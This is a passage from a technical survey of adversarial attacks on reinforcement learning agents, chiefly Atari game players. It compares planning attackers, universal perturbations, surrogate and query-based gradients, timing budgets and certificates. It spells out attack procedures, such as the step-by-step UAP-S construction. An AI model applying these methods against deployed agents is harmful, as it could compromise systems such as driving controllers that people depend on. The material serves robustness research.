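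By this measure, the undefended A3C agent scores −21 in Pong at 1/255. In Road Runner, the SA-DQN agent scores 0, although it scored 44,300 under PGD. RADIAL-DQN keeps its full score in all four games.

The estimate can be too pessimistic because the bounds are loose, so the list may include actions that no perturbation can cause. It can also be too optimistic, because choosing the worst action at each step may not lead to the worst episode. Oikarinen and colleagues checked it against an exhaustive search on the very short task of earning the first point in Freeway within 80 frames. The two methods agreed at three of five epsilons. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy estimate was too high in the remaining three. The zero score in Road Runner is therefore a reason to doubt SA-DQN, but it does not prove that an attacker could reduce the score to zero.

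### The strongest attacker's own decision problem

An attacker who plans ahead faces the same kind of problem as a game-playing agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) set up this problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by treating the fixed agent as part of the environment.

- The attacker's state is the true state of the game.
- Its action is the observation that it shows the agent, which must lie in B(s).
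- The agent reacts, and the game moves on with the probabilities that this reaction produces.
- The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the strongest attacker is simply its optimal policy. The value W(s) that it leaves to the agent satisfies

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γW(s′)],

where the agent acts on ŝ and the game moves from s to s′. The important term is W(s′) on the right, which assumes that the attack continues.

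In the toy game of Pong, for example, an attacker using a loss based on the agent's ordinary Q-values has no reason to cause the first ten wrong moves. W includes the later wrong moves, so an attacker who minimises W has a reason to cause the early ones, because they lead to a lost point.

An attacker that plans ahead can defeat an agent that has no neural network. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues solved a small grid world exactly and stored the best action for each square in a table. The attacker could only shift the agent's reported position to a neighbouring square, yet it repeatedly made the agent run into a trap. Smoothing a network would not fix this weakness, because it comes from the policy itself.

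For larger problems, the attacker trains a second network to output the perturbation, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This doesn't require the agent's gradients, but the attacker must run the agent many times and observe the rewards. On two simulated robots, the earlier Robust Sarsa attack made the agent stop moving, while the learned attacker made it run backwards.

The same paper uses this attacker for training, in a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA improves the attacker while the agent stays fixed, then improves the agent while the attacker stays fixed, and repeats. When the attacker is fixed, the agent cannot see the true state of the game, but past observations and actions can help it infer that state. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some agents a memory, and found them more robust.

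### Planning attacks on image-based agents

On Atari, the attacker in this construction would have to learn to output a whole image of 7,056 or 28,224 numbers at every decision. Sun and colleagues consider this computationally intractable, so their PA-AD attack splits the task in two. A learned "director" chooses only how the agent's action probabilities should change, using at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. An "actor", which needs no learning, then uses the victim's gradient to find a perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. The director is rewarded for the reward the agent loses and learns by trial and error.

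Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attacker always pushes to the limit in its chosen direction, so the director does not need to learn how far to push. The proof assumes that the actor reaches the limit, which a gradient search cannot guarantee. They report that PA-AD lowered scores more than earlier attacks did in their Atari and robot tasks.

Qiaoben and colleagues separate planning from perturbing more completely. They first train a *deceptive policy*, an agent that plays the real game with the rewards reversed and so learns to score as little as possible. Then, at each frame, the attacker uses FGSM or PGD to make the victim's action probabilities resemble those of the deceptive policy. Training the deceptive policy took a million steps on Atari, at most a tenth of what the victims had needed.

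The table compares this two-stage attack with the best one-step loss tested, taking the better of FGSM and ten-step PGD in each case. All the attacks had the same l2 limit, and each score is an average over five episodes.

| Victim and game | No attack | Random noise | Best one-step loss | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Q*bert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 158 | 14 |
| DQN, Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 80 | 0 |
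| DQN, Beam Rider | 2,252 | 976 | 134 | 7 |
| A2C, Q*bert | 13,564 | 14,394 | 156 | 47 |
| A2C, Space Invaders | 634 | 459 | 109 | 27 |
| A2C, Beam Rider | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 | 188 |
| PPO, Q*bert | 16,999 | 16,275 | 331 | 127 |
| PPO, Space Invaders | 952 | 769 | 172 | 166 |
| PPO, Beam Rider | 1,873 | 1,788 | 508 | 365 |

The two-stage attack gave the lowest score in every row, though the differences for A2C in Beam Rider and PPO in Space Invaders are well within the variation between episodes. The DQN agent in Space Invaders scored zero in all five of its games.

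None of these victims had any defence, and attacks using one-step losses had already removed between 73 and 99 per cent of their scores, so the extra effort changes little when measuring ordinary agents. It matters more for a hardened agent that keeps its whole score under PGD, because the test is whether *any* attack within the limit can succeed. The 2021 learned attacker lowered the rewards of robustly trained robot agents further than earlier attacks had, but Qiaoben and colleagues' Atari results do not cover robustly trained agents.

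### How far the result depends on the attacker's training

A learned attacker is itself trained by reinforcement learning, and if that training goes badly, the agent looks more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when the attacker is a neural network. An optimal attack could not lose to another under the same perturbation limit, yet in Qiaoben and colleagues' tests the two-stage attack beat the learned attacker on three of four simulated robots. On Hopper, the learned attacker left the agent with a return of 637, and the two-stage attack left it with 112. The learned attacker was stronger only on HalfCheetah, where it left a return of −658, compared with −315 for the two-stage attack.

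Results from Robust Sarsa, which also has to train a network, vary even more. It cut Hopper's return to 779 in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiment but only to 2,808 in Qiaoben and colleagues', at nearly the same epsilon. The victims were different agents, which may explain some of the gap. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies for each victim and used the one with the median reward, which guards against a lucky run. An evaluator who wants the worst case would have more reason to use the strongest of the five.

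Attacks that need no training also depend on their settings. Of the 2026 tools, WMAttack searches for the best settings in each game, ARB4WM averages over several losses and epsilons, and RoAd-RL supplies fixed defaults, which make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

Averaging over attacks is suitable for ranking agents, but it overstates how well an agent would do against the strongest attack. In their 2020 robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return over five attacks, which is closer to the worst case. Searching for the strongest attack in each game comes closer still, but the comparison is fair only if every agent gets the same search effort. Otherwise, the least-tested agent may appear to be the most robust.

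### What a certificate adds

An attack, however strong, gives only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return. If an attack leaves the agent with 15 points, the worst case is 15 or lower. A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return.

The convex relaxation used in training can provide a guarantee for individual frames. It gives an upper limit on how far the value of each other action could exceed that of the agent's preferred action under any perturbation within epsilon. If none of these limits is above zero, no attacker restricted to such perturbations can change the action on that frame, whatever loss it uses and however well it plans. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such frames the *action certification rate*. At an epsilon of 1/255, their relaxation-trained agents reached 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in Bank Heist and 47.5 per cent in Road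 Runner.

For the Pong games tested, the guarantee extends to the final score. If every action is certain to stay the same, the game produces the same frames, and the agent wins its 21 points. Atari tests start from random positions, and no one can try them all, so the guarantee does not cover games that begin differently.

If fewer than 100 per cent of the agent's actions are certified, the action certificates no longer certify its score. Each uncertain frame splits the game into several possible continuations. With m possible actions at each of n uncertain frames, the evaluator would have to play out mⁿ games. (Zhang and colleagues print nᵐ.) At Bank Heist's rate, about 16 of a thousand decisions would be uncertain, and two options at each would give 65,536 games. At Road Runner's rate, 525 would be uncertain, and the number of games would have 159 digits. These figures are too low if the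 agent meets more uncertain frames after leaving its usual path.

A low certification rate does not prove that an agent is weak, since the bounds may be loose. The SA-DQN agent trained with PGD had a rate of zero in Pong and still kept all 21 points under attack. A high rate at one epsilon also does not guarantee a high rate at a larger one. In Oikarinen and colleagues' Pong tests, SA-DQN had a rate of 100 per cent at 1/255 and RADIAL had 89.4, but at 5/255 SA-DQN lost almost every point while RADIAL lost none.

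## Computing time per frame

In ordinary Atari tests, the emulator produces the next image only after it receives an action, so an attack that takes a minute per frame does as much harm as one that takes a millisecond. Speed matters when the game runs at its normal 60 images a second, because the attacker then has to finish before the agent acts. Computing time also limits how many episodes and agents a laboratory can test.

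### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass computes the action scores from the input. A backward pass then computes the gradient with respect to all 28,224 input values at once, which takes about as long as one or two forward passes.

An attacker who can only query the network has to estimate the derivatives one at a time, with two forward passes per pixel, or 14,112 queries for an 84 by 84 frame. Xiao and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries by sampling pixels at random and then searching around those with large derivatives. Such estimates are still unlikely to be faster than FGSM, since thousands of forward passes take far longer than one backward pass. Xiao and colleagues suggest that they can be faster because they avoid the backward pass, but their own comparison of attacks lists the frame-by-frame versions as too slow for real time.

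Schott and colleagues give rough costs for the main gradient attacks, per attacked input:

| Attack | Passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| PGD | Tens to hundreds of each |
| DeepFool | Tens to hundreds backward |
| FAB | Hundreds to thousands backward |
| Carlini-Wagner | Thousands to tens of thousands backward |
| AutoAttack, a set of several attacks run together | Thousands to tens of thousands of each |

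These figures are orders of magnitude, and the attacker's choice of step count can change an attack's position in the table. The ten-step PGD common in Atari tests is at the low end of PGD's range. Schott and colleagues count one forward and backward pass for the MAD attack. That is too few if the attack starts from the clean input, where the gradient is zero.

### The deadline in a running game

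At 60 frames a second, a new frame appears every 16.7 milliseconds. To find the most time an attacker can use without pausing the game, Tekgul and Marchal subtract the agent's response time (the time it takes to run its network and carry out the action) from this interval. They timed FGSM on three Pong agents, using a computer with two 12-core Intel Xeon processors and an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card.

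| Agent | Time available | FGSM | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 8% |
| PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 13% |
| A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 13% |

FGSM therefore meets the deadline easily. Multiplying these times by the number of steps gives an estimate for longer attacks on the same computer:

| Gradient steps | DQN | PPO and A2C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 ms | 21 ms |
| 50 | 65 ms | 105 ms |
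| 1,000 | 1.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 10,000 | 13 s | 21 s |

An attacker can compute ten steps between two frames for the DQN agent but not for the other two. If the agent repeats each action for four frames, it decides only once every 66.7 ms, which is enough time for ten steps on all three agents and just enough for 50 on DQN. A 1,000-step attack on DQN takes about 20 decision intervals.

An attack that meets the 66.7 ms limit can keep pace with the game and still delay the agent. The newest frame in the stack doesn't exist until the end of the interval, so an attacker who computes for 65 ms delivers the frame 65 ms late. The agent would then react almost one full decision interval late, which might lower its score even without a perturbation. An attacker who wants to leave the agent's timing unchanged has to meet the shorter limit.

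Several papers describe earlier gradient attacks as too slow for real use. Xiao and colleagues write that existing attacks on observations need too much computation to run in real time, although they rated FGSM as fast enough. Tekgul and Marchal write that earlier attacks are either too slow or require the attacker to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory. By their timings, FGSM is fast enough, but it does require rewriting those frames.

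They also argue that iterative attacks cannot work on a live system, because the attacker would have to query the agent repeatedly and reset the environment. But a white-box attacker can run all the PGD steps on a copy of the network while the game continues. The objection about speed holds for Carlini-Wagner and long runs of PGD, and ten-step PGD is borderline.

For a laboratory, the relevant figure is the total computing time over all decisions. At the same 1.3 ms per step, attacking a Pong episode of 1,250 decisions would take 1.6 seconds with FGSM, 16 seconds with ten-step PGD and 27 minutes with a 1,000-step attack. Averaging over 1,000 episodes, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues did, would take about four and a half hours with ten steps and 19 days with 1,000. Running many games in parallel shortens these times considerably but leaves the ratio between the attacks roughly the same.

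### One perturbation for every frame

An attacker can do most of the computation before the game begins by using a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every input. The only computation left during play is the addition. Tekgul and Marchal produced two such attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, by adapting a method for image classifiers.

1. The attacker watches the agent play one episode, saves every stacked input and copies the agent's network.
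2. The attacker keeps only the inputs on which the choice of action matters most. To find them, the attacker passes the Q-values for each input through a softmax and computes the variance of the results. Inputs with at least the average variance stay in the set.
3. The perturbation r starts at zero.
4. For each saved input s, the attacker checks whether the copied network still chooses the same action on s + r as on s. If it does, DeepFool finds the smallest addition to r that changes the action.
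5. The attacker adds this to r and cuts every value back to the range from −ε to ε. (The printed formula takes the sign of a number that is never negative, which would lose both the size and the direction of the change, so this must be what it means.)
6. After going through all the saved inputs, the attacker measures the share on which r changes the action. The search stops at 95 per cent or after a maximum number of rounds. Otherwise, it returns to step 4.

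The UAP-S perturbation has 28,224 values, with a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack. UAP-O averages DeepFool's gradients over the frames to obtain a single pattern of 7,056 values, which it applies to all four. Because the pattern doesn't depend on a frame's position in the stack, the attacker only has to alter each frame once.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method. Their attacker computes the gradient on each of the first k frames of an episode, averages the gradients, and adds

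r = ε · sign(average gradient)

to every later frame. The number of frames required depends on the game. In one version, they estimated the gradients from queries and used only the fifth of the first k frames with the largest variance in Q-values. In Pong, k = 10 already gave a strong attack, so two frames were enough. In the driving game Enduro, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60.

Tekgul and Marchal tested this method and a universal version, which computes the averaged gradient from a previously recorded episode. The table gives the computing times for the DQN agent in Pong and the average returns of the DQN agents in Pong and Freeway at an epsilon of 0.01.

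| Attack | Time before play | Time during play | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | – | 1.3 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged gradient, same episode | – | 5.3 s, once per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| Averaged gradient, earlier episode | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per input | −19.8 | 4.0 |

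Adding a precomputed perturbation is about 50 times as fast as FGSM. UAP-O takes longer to prepare than UAP-S, probably because a single pattern that works for all four frames is harder to find. For the A2C agent, preparation took 11 seconds for UAP-S and 56 seconds for UAP-O. For PPO, it took 42 and 138 seconds. The UAP-O figures for DQN and PPO are identical, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.

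Preparation reduces the delay during play but does not necessarily reduce the total computation. In the 36 seconds it takes to prepare UAP-S, an attacker could compute about 28,000 FGSM perturbations, enough for 22 Pong episodes of 1,250 decisions. For fewer episodes than that, FGSM uses less computing time.

The two papers disagree on whether the same-episode attack runs in real time. Xiao and colleagues mark it as real-time, while Tekgul and Marchal find that the game must either pause or continue without a perturbation for 102 decisions on average. The delay may come from their implementation. At the speed of FGSM, an attacker could compute about 4,000 gradients in 5.3 seconds, far more than one for each of the 160 frames used in Enduro. An attacker could also compute one gradient at each decision, taking 1.3 ms each time, and keep a running total so that no long calculation remains at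 the end.

### Why a fixed pattern loses strength

A universal perturbation would be as strong as FGSM if the network's gradient were the same on every frame, but it loses strength where the gradient changes sign between frames. In the earlier linear agent, every weight has a size of 0.05. If a fixed pattern has the correct sign at 60 per cent of the pixels on a given frame, the other 40 per cent push the action scores the wrong way, and the net effect is 20 per cent of FGSM's. At an epsilon of 0.001, the pattern shifts the gap between the actions by 0.28, compared with 1.41 for FGSM. The attacker would need an epsilon of 0.005 to match FGSM, though the pattern's shift is still over 30 times the typical shift from random signs.

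A fixed pattern also can't easily change different actions in different directions. In a linear agent with only "up" and "down", it always shifts the gap between the two actions the same way. If it favours "up", it changes the agent's action on frames where the agent would have moved down and has no effect on the rest. In Pong, this can be enough, since a paddle that only moves up will miss most balls. Averaging makes the problem worse because gradients that discourage "up" partly cancel those that discourage "down". To change nearly all the actions, which is the goal of UAP-S, the attacker has to exploit either the network's nonlinearity or switches between duplicate actions.

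Tests on nine undefended Atari agents are consistent with this. UAP-S was second only to FGSM in almost every case, and it cut the return by more than half for all nine agents once epsilon reached 0.004. UAP-O became effective from about 0.006 and was roughly as strong as the two averaged-gradient attacks. At 0.01, all these attacks ruined the same eight agents as FGSM, so the loss of strength is clearest at small perturbations.

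Averaging a few gradients works partly because Atari frames resemble one another. Tekgul and Marchal also tried the averaged-gradient attack on a standard photograph classifier, with a perturbation limit of about 0.04 on the 0–1 scale. It changed the classification of at most 30 per cent of the pictures, compared with 78 per cent for the universal method on which they based UAP-S. An agent that sees more varied scenes would probably be harder to attack with an averaged gradient.

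Their results for simulated robots are weaker for a different reason. The attacks on these robots' PPO agents minimised the critic's value estimate, which does not necessarily change the action, and needed an epsilon of 0.2 to be effective. UAP-S still did more damage than FGSM to the Walker2d agent at epsilon values of 0.12 and above, so FGSM is not always the stronger attack.

Another way to move computation offline is to train a second network that takes a frame as input and outputs a perturbation in one forward pass. Xiao and colleagues trained one against a fixed agent, and it did more damage than FGSM in a driving simulator. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, which can also take earlier frames and perturbations into account. Its attack beat earlier attacks trained on the agent's reward by about 3 per cent. A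 single pass through a large transformer may still take longer than FGSM's two passes through a small Atari network.

### Larger networks and newer hardware

A faster card than the P5000, which was already old when Tekgul and Marchal used it, would probably not speed up FGSM much on such a small network. Their agents use the 2015 version of the DQN network, whose layer sizes Xiao and colleagues list. Those sizes imply about 9.3 million multiplications and as many additions per forward pass. A forward and a backward pass together take roughly 40 million operations. At its peak of about 9 trillion operations a second, the P5000 could finish these in about 0.004 ms. Almost all of the measured 1.3 ms is therefore probably fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the card and moving data.

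Timings on the robot agents provide a check on this estimate. FGSM took 0.31 ms on Walker2d, whose input has 17 numbers, and 0.35 ms on Humanoid, whose input has 376. Humanoid's input is 22 times as large, but the attack took only 13 per cent longer.

For a much larger network, arithmetic would take up most of the computing time. A network that needs a thousand times as many operations as the Atari one would take at least 4 ms on the P5000, and around 12 ms if the card ran at a more realistic third of its peak speed. FGSM would then only just fit between two images, and a faster card would shorten the computation almost in proportion to its speed.

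The attack and the agent's decision must both finish within the interval. If the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass, FGSM takes twice as long as the agent's decision on the same hardware, so both fit if the agent needs less than a third of the interval. In the Pong measurements, FGSM took between two and four times the agent's response time. An agent that already uses most of the interval leaves too little time for a gradient attack unless the attacker has faster hardware.

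More complex attacks can still be too slow to keep up with a game, even on newer hardware. In more recent measurements on an RTX 3090 graphics card, Sun, Liu and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to generate each perturbed frame with a standard diffusion model and about 0.2 seconds with a faster one. In 0.2 seconds, an Atari game at normal speed shows 12 screen images and the agent makes three decisions. The faster model could therefore keep up only with a system that makes no more than five decisions a second, although the researchers describe it as suitable for real-time attacks.

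An attack that runs too slowly may also be detectable. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes PGD running inside a car's control loop, just before the network that interprets the camera image. Each gradient step delayed the loop, so frames queued up, the frame rate fell and the steering often oscillated. In such a test, some of the steering error may come from late images rather than altered pixels. Running the same computation but giving the network the clean image would separate the two effects.

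### The cost of training against the attack

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop, and each attack step adds a backward pass to every update. An ordinary update needs one backward pass, so training on K-step PGD examples needs 1 + K. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that, for world models, FGSM from a random start doubles the number of backward passes, two-step PGD triples it and three-step PGD quadruples it. The two PGD attacks did not consistently give better results than FGSM.

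By the same formula, ten-step PGD needs 11 times as many backward passes as ordinary training. The total training time of a game-playing agent rises by less, because running the emulator and choosing actions also take time. If updates account for half the training time, training takes 1.5 times as long with FGSM and six times as long with ten-step PGD. For comparison, the convex relaxations that Zhang and colleagues used with DQN made training about three times as long.

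FGSM training is faster than PGD training, but the resistance it produces can collapse, as it has in image classifiers. A developer who uses FGSM therefore still needs to test the agent with PGD from time to time during training. These tests take much less computing time than using PGD in every update, because a small sample of frames is enough to show a collapse.

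## Access to the network and to its input

FGSM is fast enough to run during a game, but the attacker also needs a gradient and a way to get the perturbation into the network. The standard white-box attack requires the victim's weights, write access to frames the agent has already stored, and an input that accepts fractional grey levels. Critics have objected to each requirement.

### Gradients from a surrogate

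An attacker who lacks the weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate network and add it to the victim's input. This works only if the perturbation *transfers*, meaning that it also misleads a network it wasn't computed for. Perturbations were known to transfer between image classifiers, but classifiers learn from a fixed set of pictures. An agent's training frames depend on how it plays, so Huang and colleagues thought that two agents trained on the same game might learn quite different features. They tested transfer in two black-box settings.

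- **Across policies.** The attacker can use the training environment and knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings, but not its random initial weights. The surrogate is another network trained with the same algorithm.
- **Across algorithms.** The attacker doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings either. The surrogate is a network trained with a different algorithm.

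Huang and colleagues tried every pairing of surrogate and victim among their best networks. Attacks using the victim's own weights reduced return the most, followed by those using surrogates trained with the same algorithm, then those using surrogates trained with a different algorithm. Even the last group reduced return significantly in most games, especially at larger epsilons.

Transfer weakens the attack because some of the signs are wrong, which is also why a fixed pattern is weaker than FGSM. If the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign at 80 per cent of the linear agent's pixels, the attack keeps 60 per cent of its white-box strength. An attacker can compensate by making epsilon about 1.7 times as large.

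The l1 attack remained almost as effective when transferred, even across algorithms, for most combinations of game and algorithm. This is plausibly because the attacker only needs the surrogate to find the few most influential pixels. For example, two Pong agents may differ in how they respond to thousands of background pixels but still be sensitive to a second ball in the same places.

Transfer across algorithms was easier in these tests than it sounds, because all the networks had the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues also tried surrogates whose architecture differed from the victim's, but only in the number of filters or by one extra layer. Perturbations computed on these surrogates still harmed the victim in TORCS, a driving simulator.

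Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that transfer is not guaranteed, so a failed transfer attack doesn't show that the victim is robust. Instead of using a surrogate, they train an attacking network by trial and error, rewarding it for the reward that the victim loses. This attack doesn't need the victim's weights, but its training uses the action that the victim rates worst in each state, so it requires access to the victim's ranking of its actions as well as the action it takes.

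### When the attacker cannot train in the victim's environment

Anyone can run Pong, but few outsiders could train an agent in a company's private simulator. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited access to the victim's environment.

An attacker can also train a surrogate to imitate the victim. Xiao and colleagues recorded short sequences of frames with the victim's Q-values and trained a surrogate to reproduce those values. In TORCS, this surrogate produced stronger attacks than one trained independently. But the method requires a Q-value for every action, and an agent in normal operation reveals only the action it takes. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes an attacker who sees only the victim's actions and rewards, but it still assumes that the attacker has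 a replica of the environment.

The attacker studied by Inkawhich and colleagues only eavesdrops on the victim and never interacts with the environment. It trains a "proxy" network on whichever signals are available.

- With frames alone, the proxy learns to predict the next frame.
- With frames and rewards, it learns to estimate the reward still to come.
- With frames and actions, it learns to predict the victim's next action.

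The attacker then computes FGSM perturbations on the proxy. A proxy that outputs a frame or a reward estimate has no top-ranked action to use as a label. Using the proxy's own output as the target would make the loss zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant to the target.

In tests on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, proxies that predicted actions did about as much damage in every game as a surrogate trained in the victim's environment, even though the proxies had a different architecture from the victim. Reward-based proxies generally needed a larger epsilon. Proxies trained on frames alone were usually weaker, but they roughly matched the surrogate in Breakout, where the next frame follows almost entirely from the current frame and the agent's move.

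Adding momentum and more gradient steps did not improve on one-step FGSM. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that these additions fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy network. Extra steps may therefore help less against an unknown network than against a known one.

Eavesdropping also takes time. The proxies trained for 2.5 million iterations on batches of 64, making 30 passes over each set of 100,000 recorded inputs. That works out to about 5.3 million recorded inputs, or roughly four days of continuous play at normal speed.

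### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can submit inputs and read the resulting action scores doesn't need a surrogate. For each pixel i, the attacker raises and lowers its value by a small amount δ and compares the losses:

gᵢ ≈ [J(x + δeᵢ) − J(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. The full stack takes 56,448 queries, four times as many as a single frame.

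Xiao and colleagues' shortcut samples pixels at random and then searches around the influential ones. It works best if those pixels lie close together, as they might around the ball or a paddle. In TORCS, it did about as much damage as the full estimate. Ten rounds of the search, or about 1,230 queries, cover at most 620 of a frame's 7,056 pixels. The sign step leaves the rest unchanged, so the perturbation is no longer dense.

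Estimating the gradient fails if the attacker sees only the agent's chosen action, because nearly every derivative is then zero, as it is for a DQN agent without the softmax. It also requires thousands of altered versions of the same frame, which Tekgul and Marchal consider impossible against a live agent. Xiao and colleagues expect query access to become more realistic as products containing such agents go on sale. A buyer could then query their own copy for as long as necessary and prepare a universal perturbation for other copies.

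| Source of the gradient | Needs the victim's environment? | What the attacker must obtain from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own network | No | Architecture and weights |
| Independently trained surrogate | Yes | Nothing |
| Xiao and colleagues' imitation | No, but needs suitable frames | Q-values for every action |
| Inkawhich and colleagues' action predictor | No | Frames and chosen actions |
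| Inkawhich and colleagues' frame predictor | No | Frames |
| Queries | No | Action scores for thousands of altered inputs |

White-box access is therefore the easiest assumption to relax. But all of these attackers must still be able to alter what the victim sees.

### Frames already in memory

FGSM needs the complete stack of four frames before it can compute a perturbation. By then, the three older frames are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker has to change them there. Tekgul and Marchal argue that an attacker with this power doesn't need FGSM, since overwriting the memory with anything would ruin the agent's performance. In their threat model, the attacker can read the agent's memory but can change only incoming frames.

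Their argument is convincing for an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered, but weaker for the kind Tekgul and Marchal assume, who wants to stay hidden. They exclude swapping frames and adding random noise because a defender could easily detect both. By the same reasoning, small changes to stored frames would be harder to notice than blank frames. But an attacker who can write to the agent's memory can probably also change the agent's actions before they reach the game, without altering any frames.

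Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, distinguish between the observations the environment provides and the internal state the agent builds from them. They consider it more realistic to attack the observations than the internal state, even for an attacker who knows the weights. Their attack computes the gradient only for the newest frame, and the older frames stay in the stack with their earlier perturbations.

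This also helps to enforce the size limit. Some implementations of the whole-stack attack may perturb a stored frame again at each decision. The agent uses each frame in four decisions, so a pixel could end up as much as four epsilons from its clean value.

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in Space Invaders, averaging results over five trained networks per algorithm and five episodes per network. Changing only the newest frame, with an epsilon of at most 0.1 grey levels (0.0004 on the 0–1 scale), more than halved the return. At 0.2 grey levels, the agents did no better than random play. An attacker therefore does not need to rewrite stored frames to cause severe damage. But these perturbations are even smaller than the 0.001 of the 2017 attack, which raises another problem.

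### Changes smaller than one grey level

An 8-bit image stores grey levels in whole steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. If a pixel has the value 100, the perturbation raises it to 100.26, and rounding returns it to 100. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a step, or about 0.002.

Rounding to 8 bits removes a perturbation of 0.001, so the perturbation can exist only after the agent's software has converted the pixels to decimals. Huang and colleagues mention this rounding to show that their perturbations are invisible, but it also means that no 8-bit camera feed or image file could deliver them.

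This doesn't make the agents safe from 8-bit attacks. In the linear agent, adding or subtracting 0.001 at all 28,224 inputs has the same effect as moving about 7,200 of them by one full 8-bit step, which is 0.0039. The attacker can choose the inputs with the largest gradients, so the full-step attack is at least as strong, and a change of 0.0039 is still very hard to see.

The table compares published results in grey levels.

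| Attack | Epsilon in grey levels | Damage | After rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest frame only (Hussenot and colleagues) | 0.1–0.2 | Return halved, then reduced to that of random play | Maximum-norm version disappears |
| FGSM on the stack (Huang and colleagues) | 0.26 | Return at least halved in many cases | Disappears |
| Ten-step PGD (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | Pong score falls from 21 to −21 | Can survive |
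| UAP-S (Tekgul and Marchal) | 1.02 | Return more than halved for all nine agents | Can survive |
| One fixed l2 pattern (Hussenot and colleagues) | 1–2 | Return reduced to that of random play | Can largely survive |
| FGSM on the stack (Tekgul and Marchal) | 2.55 | Eight of nine agents ruined | Survives |

The l1 attack of 2017 also survives rounding to whole grey levels, because it turns whole pixels black or white. The evidence that dense perturbations can ruin Atari agents therefore doesn't depend on fractions of a grey level. The evidence about which loss works best is more open to this objection, because rounding would erase the perturbations used against 11 of the 13 agents in the comparison by Sun, Zheng and colleagues.

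With slightly larger perturbations, an attacker can also control which action the agent takes. Hussenot and colleagues used iterative attacks to push a DQN agent towards the actions that Rainbow would have chosen. With perturbations of about 1.5 grey levels, the DQN agent scored almost as well as Rainbow. At 2.7 levels, the same method made an untrained network score as well as a DQN agent trained for 200 million steps. One-step FGSM could stop the agent from taking its preferred action but was too imprecise to make it take a specific alternative.

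Fixed patterns gave less consistent results. Hussenot and colleagues found that theirs did not work in Space Invaders under the maximum norm, even at 3 grey levels, but Tekgul and Marchal's worked in Pong, Breakout and Freeway at similar or smaller sizes. The two groups used different games and agents, so the results don't show which of these explains the different outcomes.

### Starting from the raw screen

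Even a whole-step perturbation requires access to the agent's software if the attacker adds it after preprocessing. Hussenot and colleagues attack "observations" that are already grey, and UAP-O has one value per pixel of the 84 by 84 frame. Neither experiment shows that an attacker could get the same result by changing the console's colour picture.

The attacker can obtain a gradient for each of the 100,800 colour values by continuing the backward pass through the conversion to grey and the shrinking, since both take weighted averages. The weights in each average add up to 1, so changing every colour value by at most epsilon can't move a processed pixel by more than epsilon.

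An attack on the raw screen loses some of its strength when the program shrinks the picture. Each processed pixel covers an area 2.5 raw pixels high and 1.9 wide, so neighbouring processed pixels share some raw pixels. If the attacker wants to brighten one processed pixel and darken the next, a raw pixel they share can't do both. If the linear agent's weights have unrelated signs and the program shrinks the picture by averaging areas, the raw-screen attack keeps about 79 per cent of the effect of an attack on the processed picture at the same epsilon.

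Merging two images by their brighter values also constrains the attacker, who can brighten a pixel by changing one image but usually has to change both to darken it. Rounding after the shrinking may also remove some single-step changes to pixel values. Because of these losses, a raw-screen attack would probably need a somewhat larger epsilon, but they don't make it impossible. The attacker would still need write access to every pixel of the raw screen.

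### An attacker who can only act in the world

A more basic objection is that most attackers cannot edit another agent's input. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give two examples in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot alter orders placed by someone else. Gleave's summary of the work, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), describes such low-level access as "rarely possible".

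Gleave and colleagues instead trained an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, to defeat a fixed victim in simulated two-player robot games. The opponent can observe the victim's actions but has no access to its weights or input. It changes what the victim sees only by moving its own body. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps and the opponents for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many.

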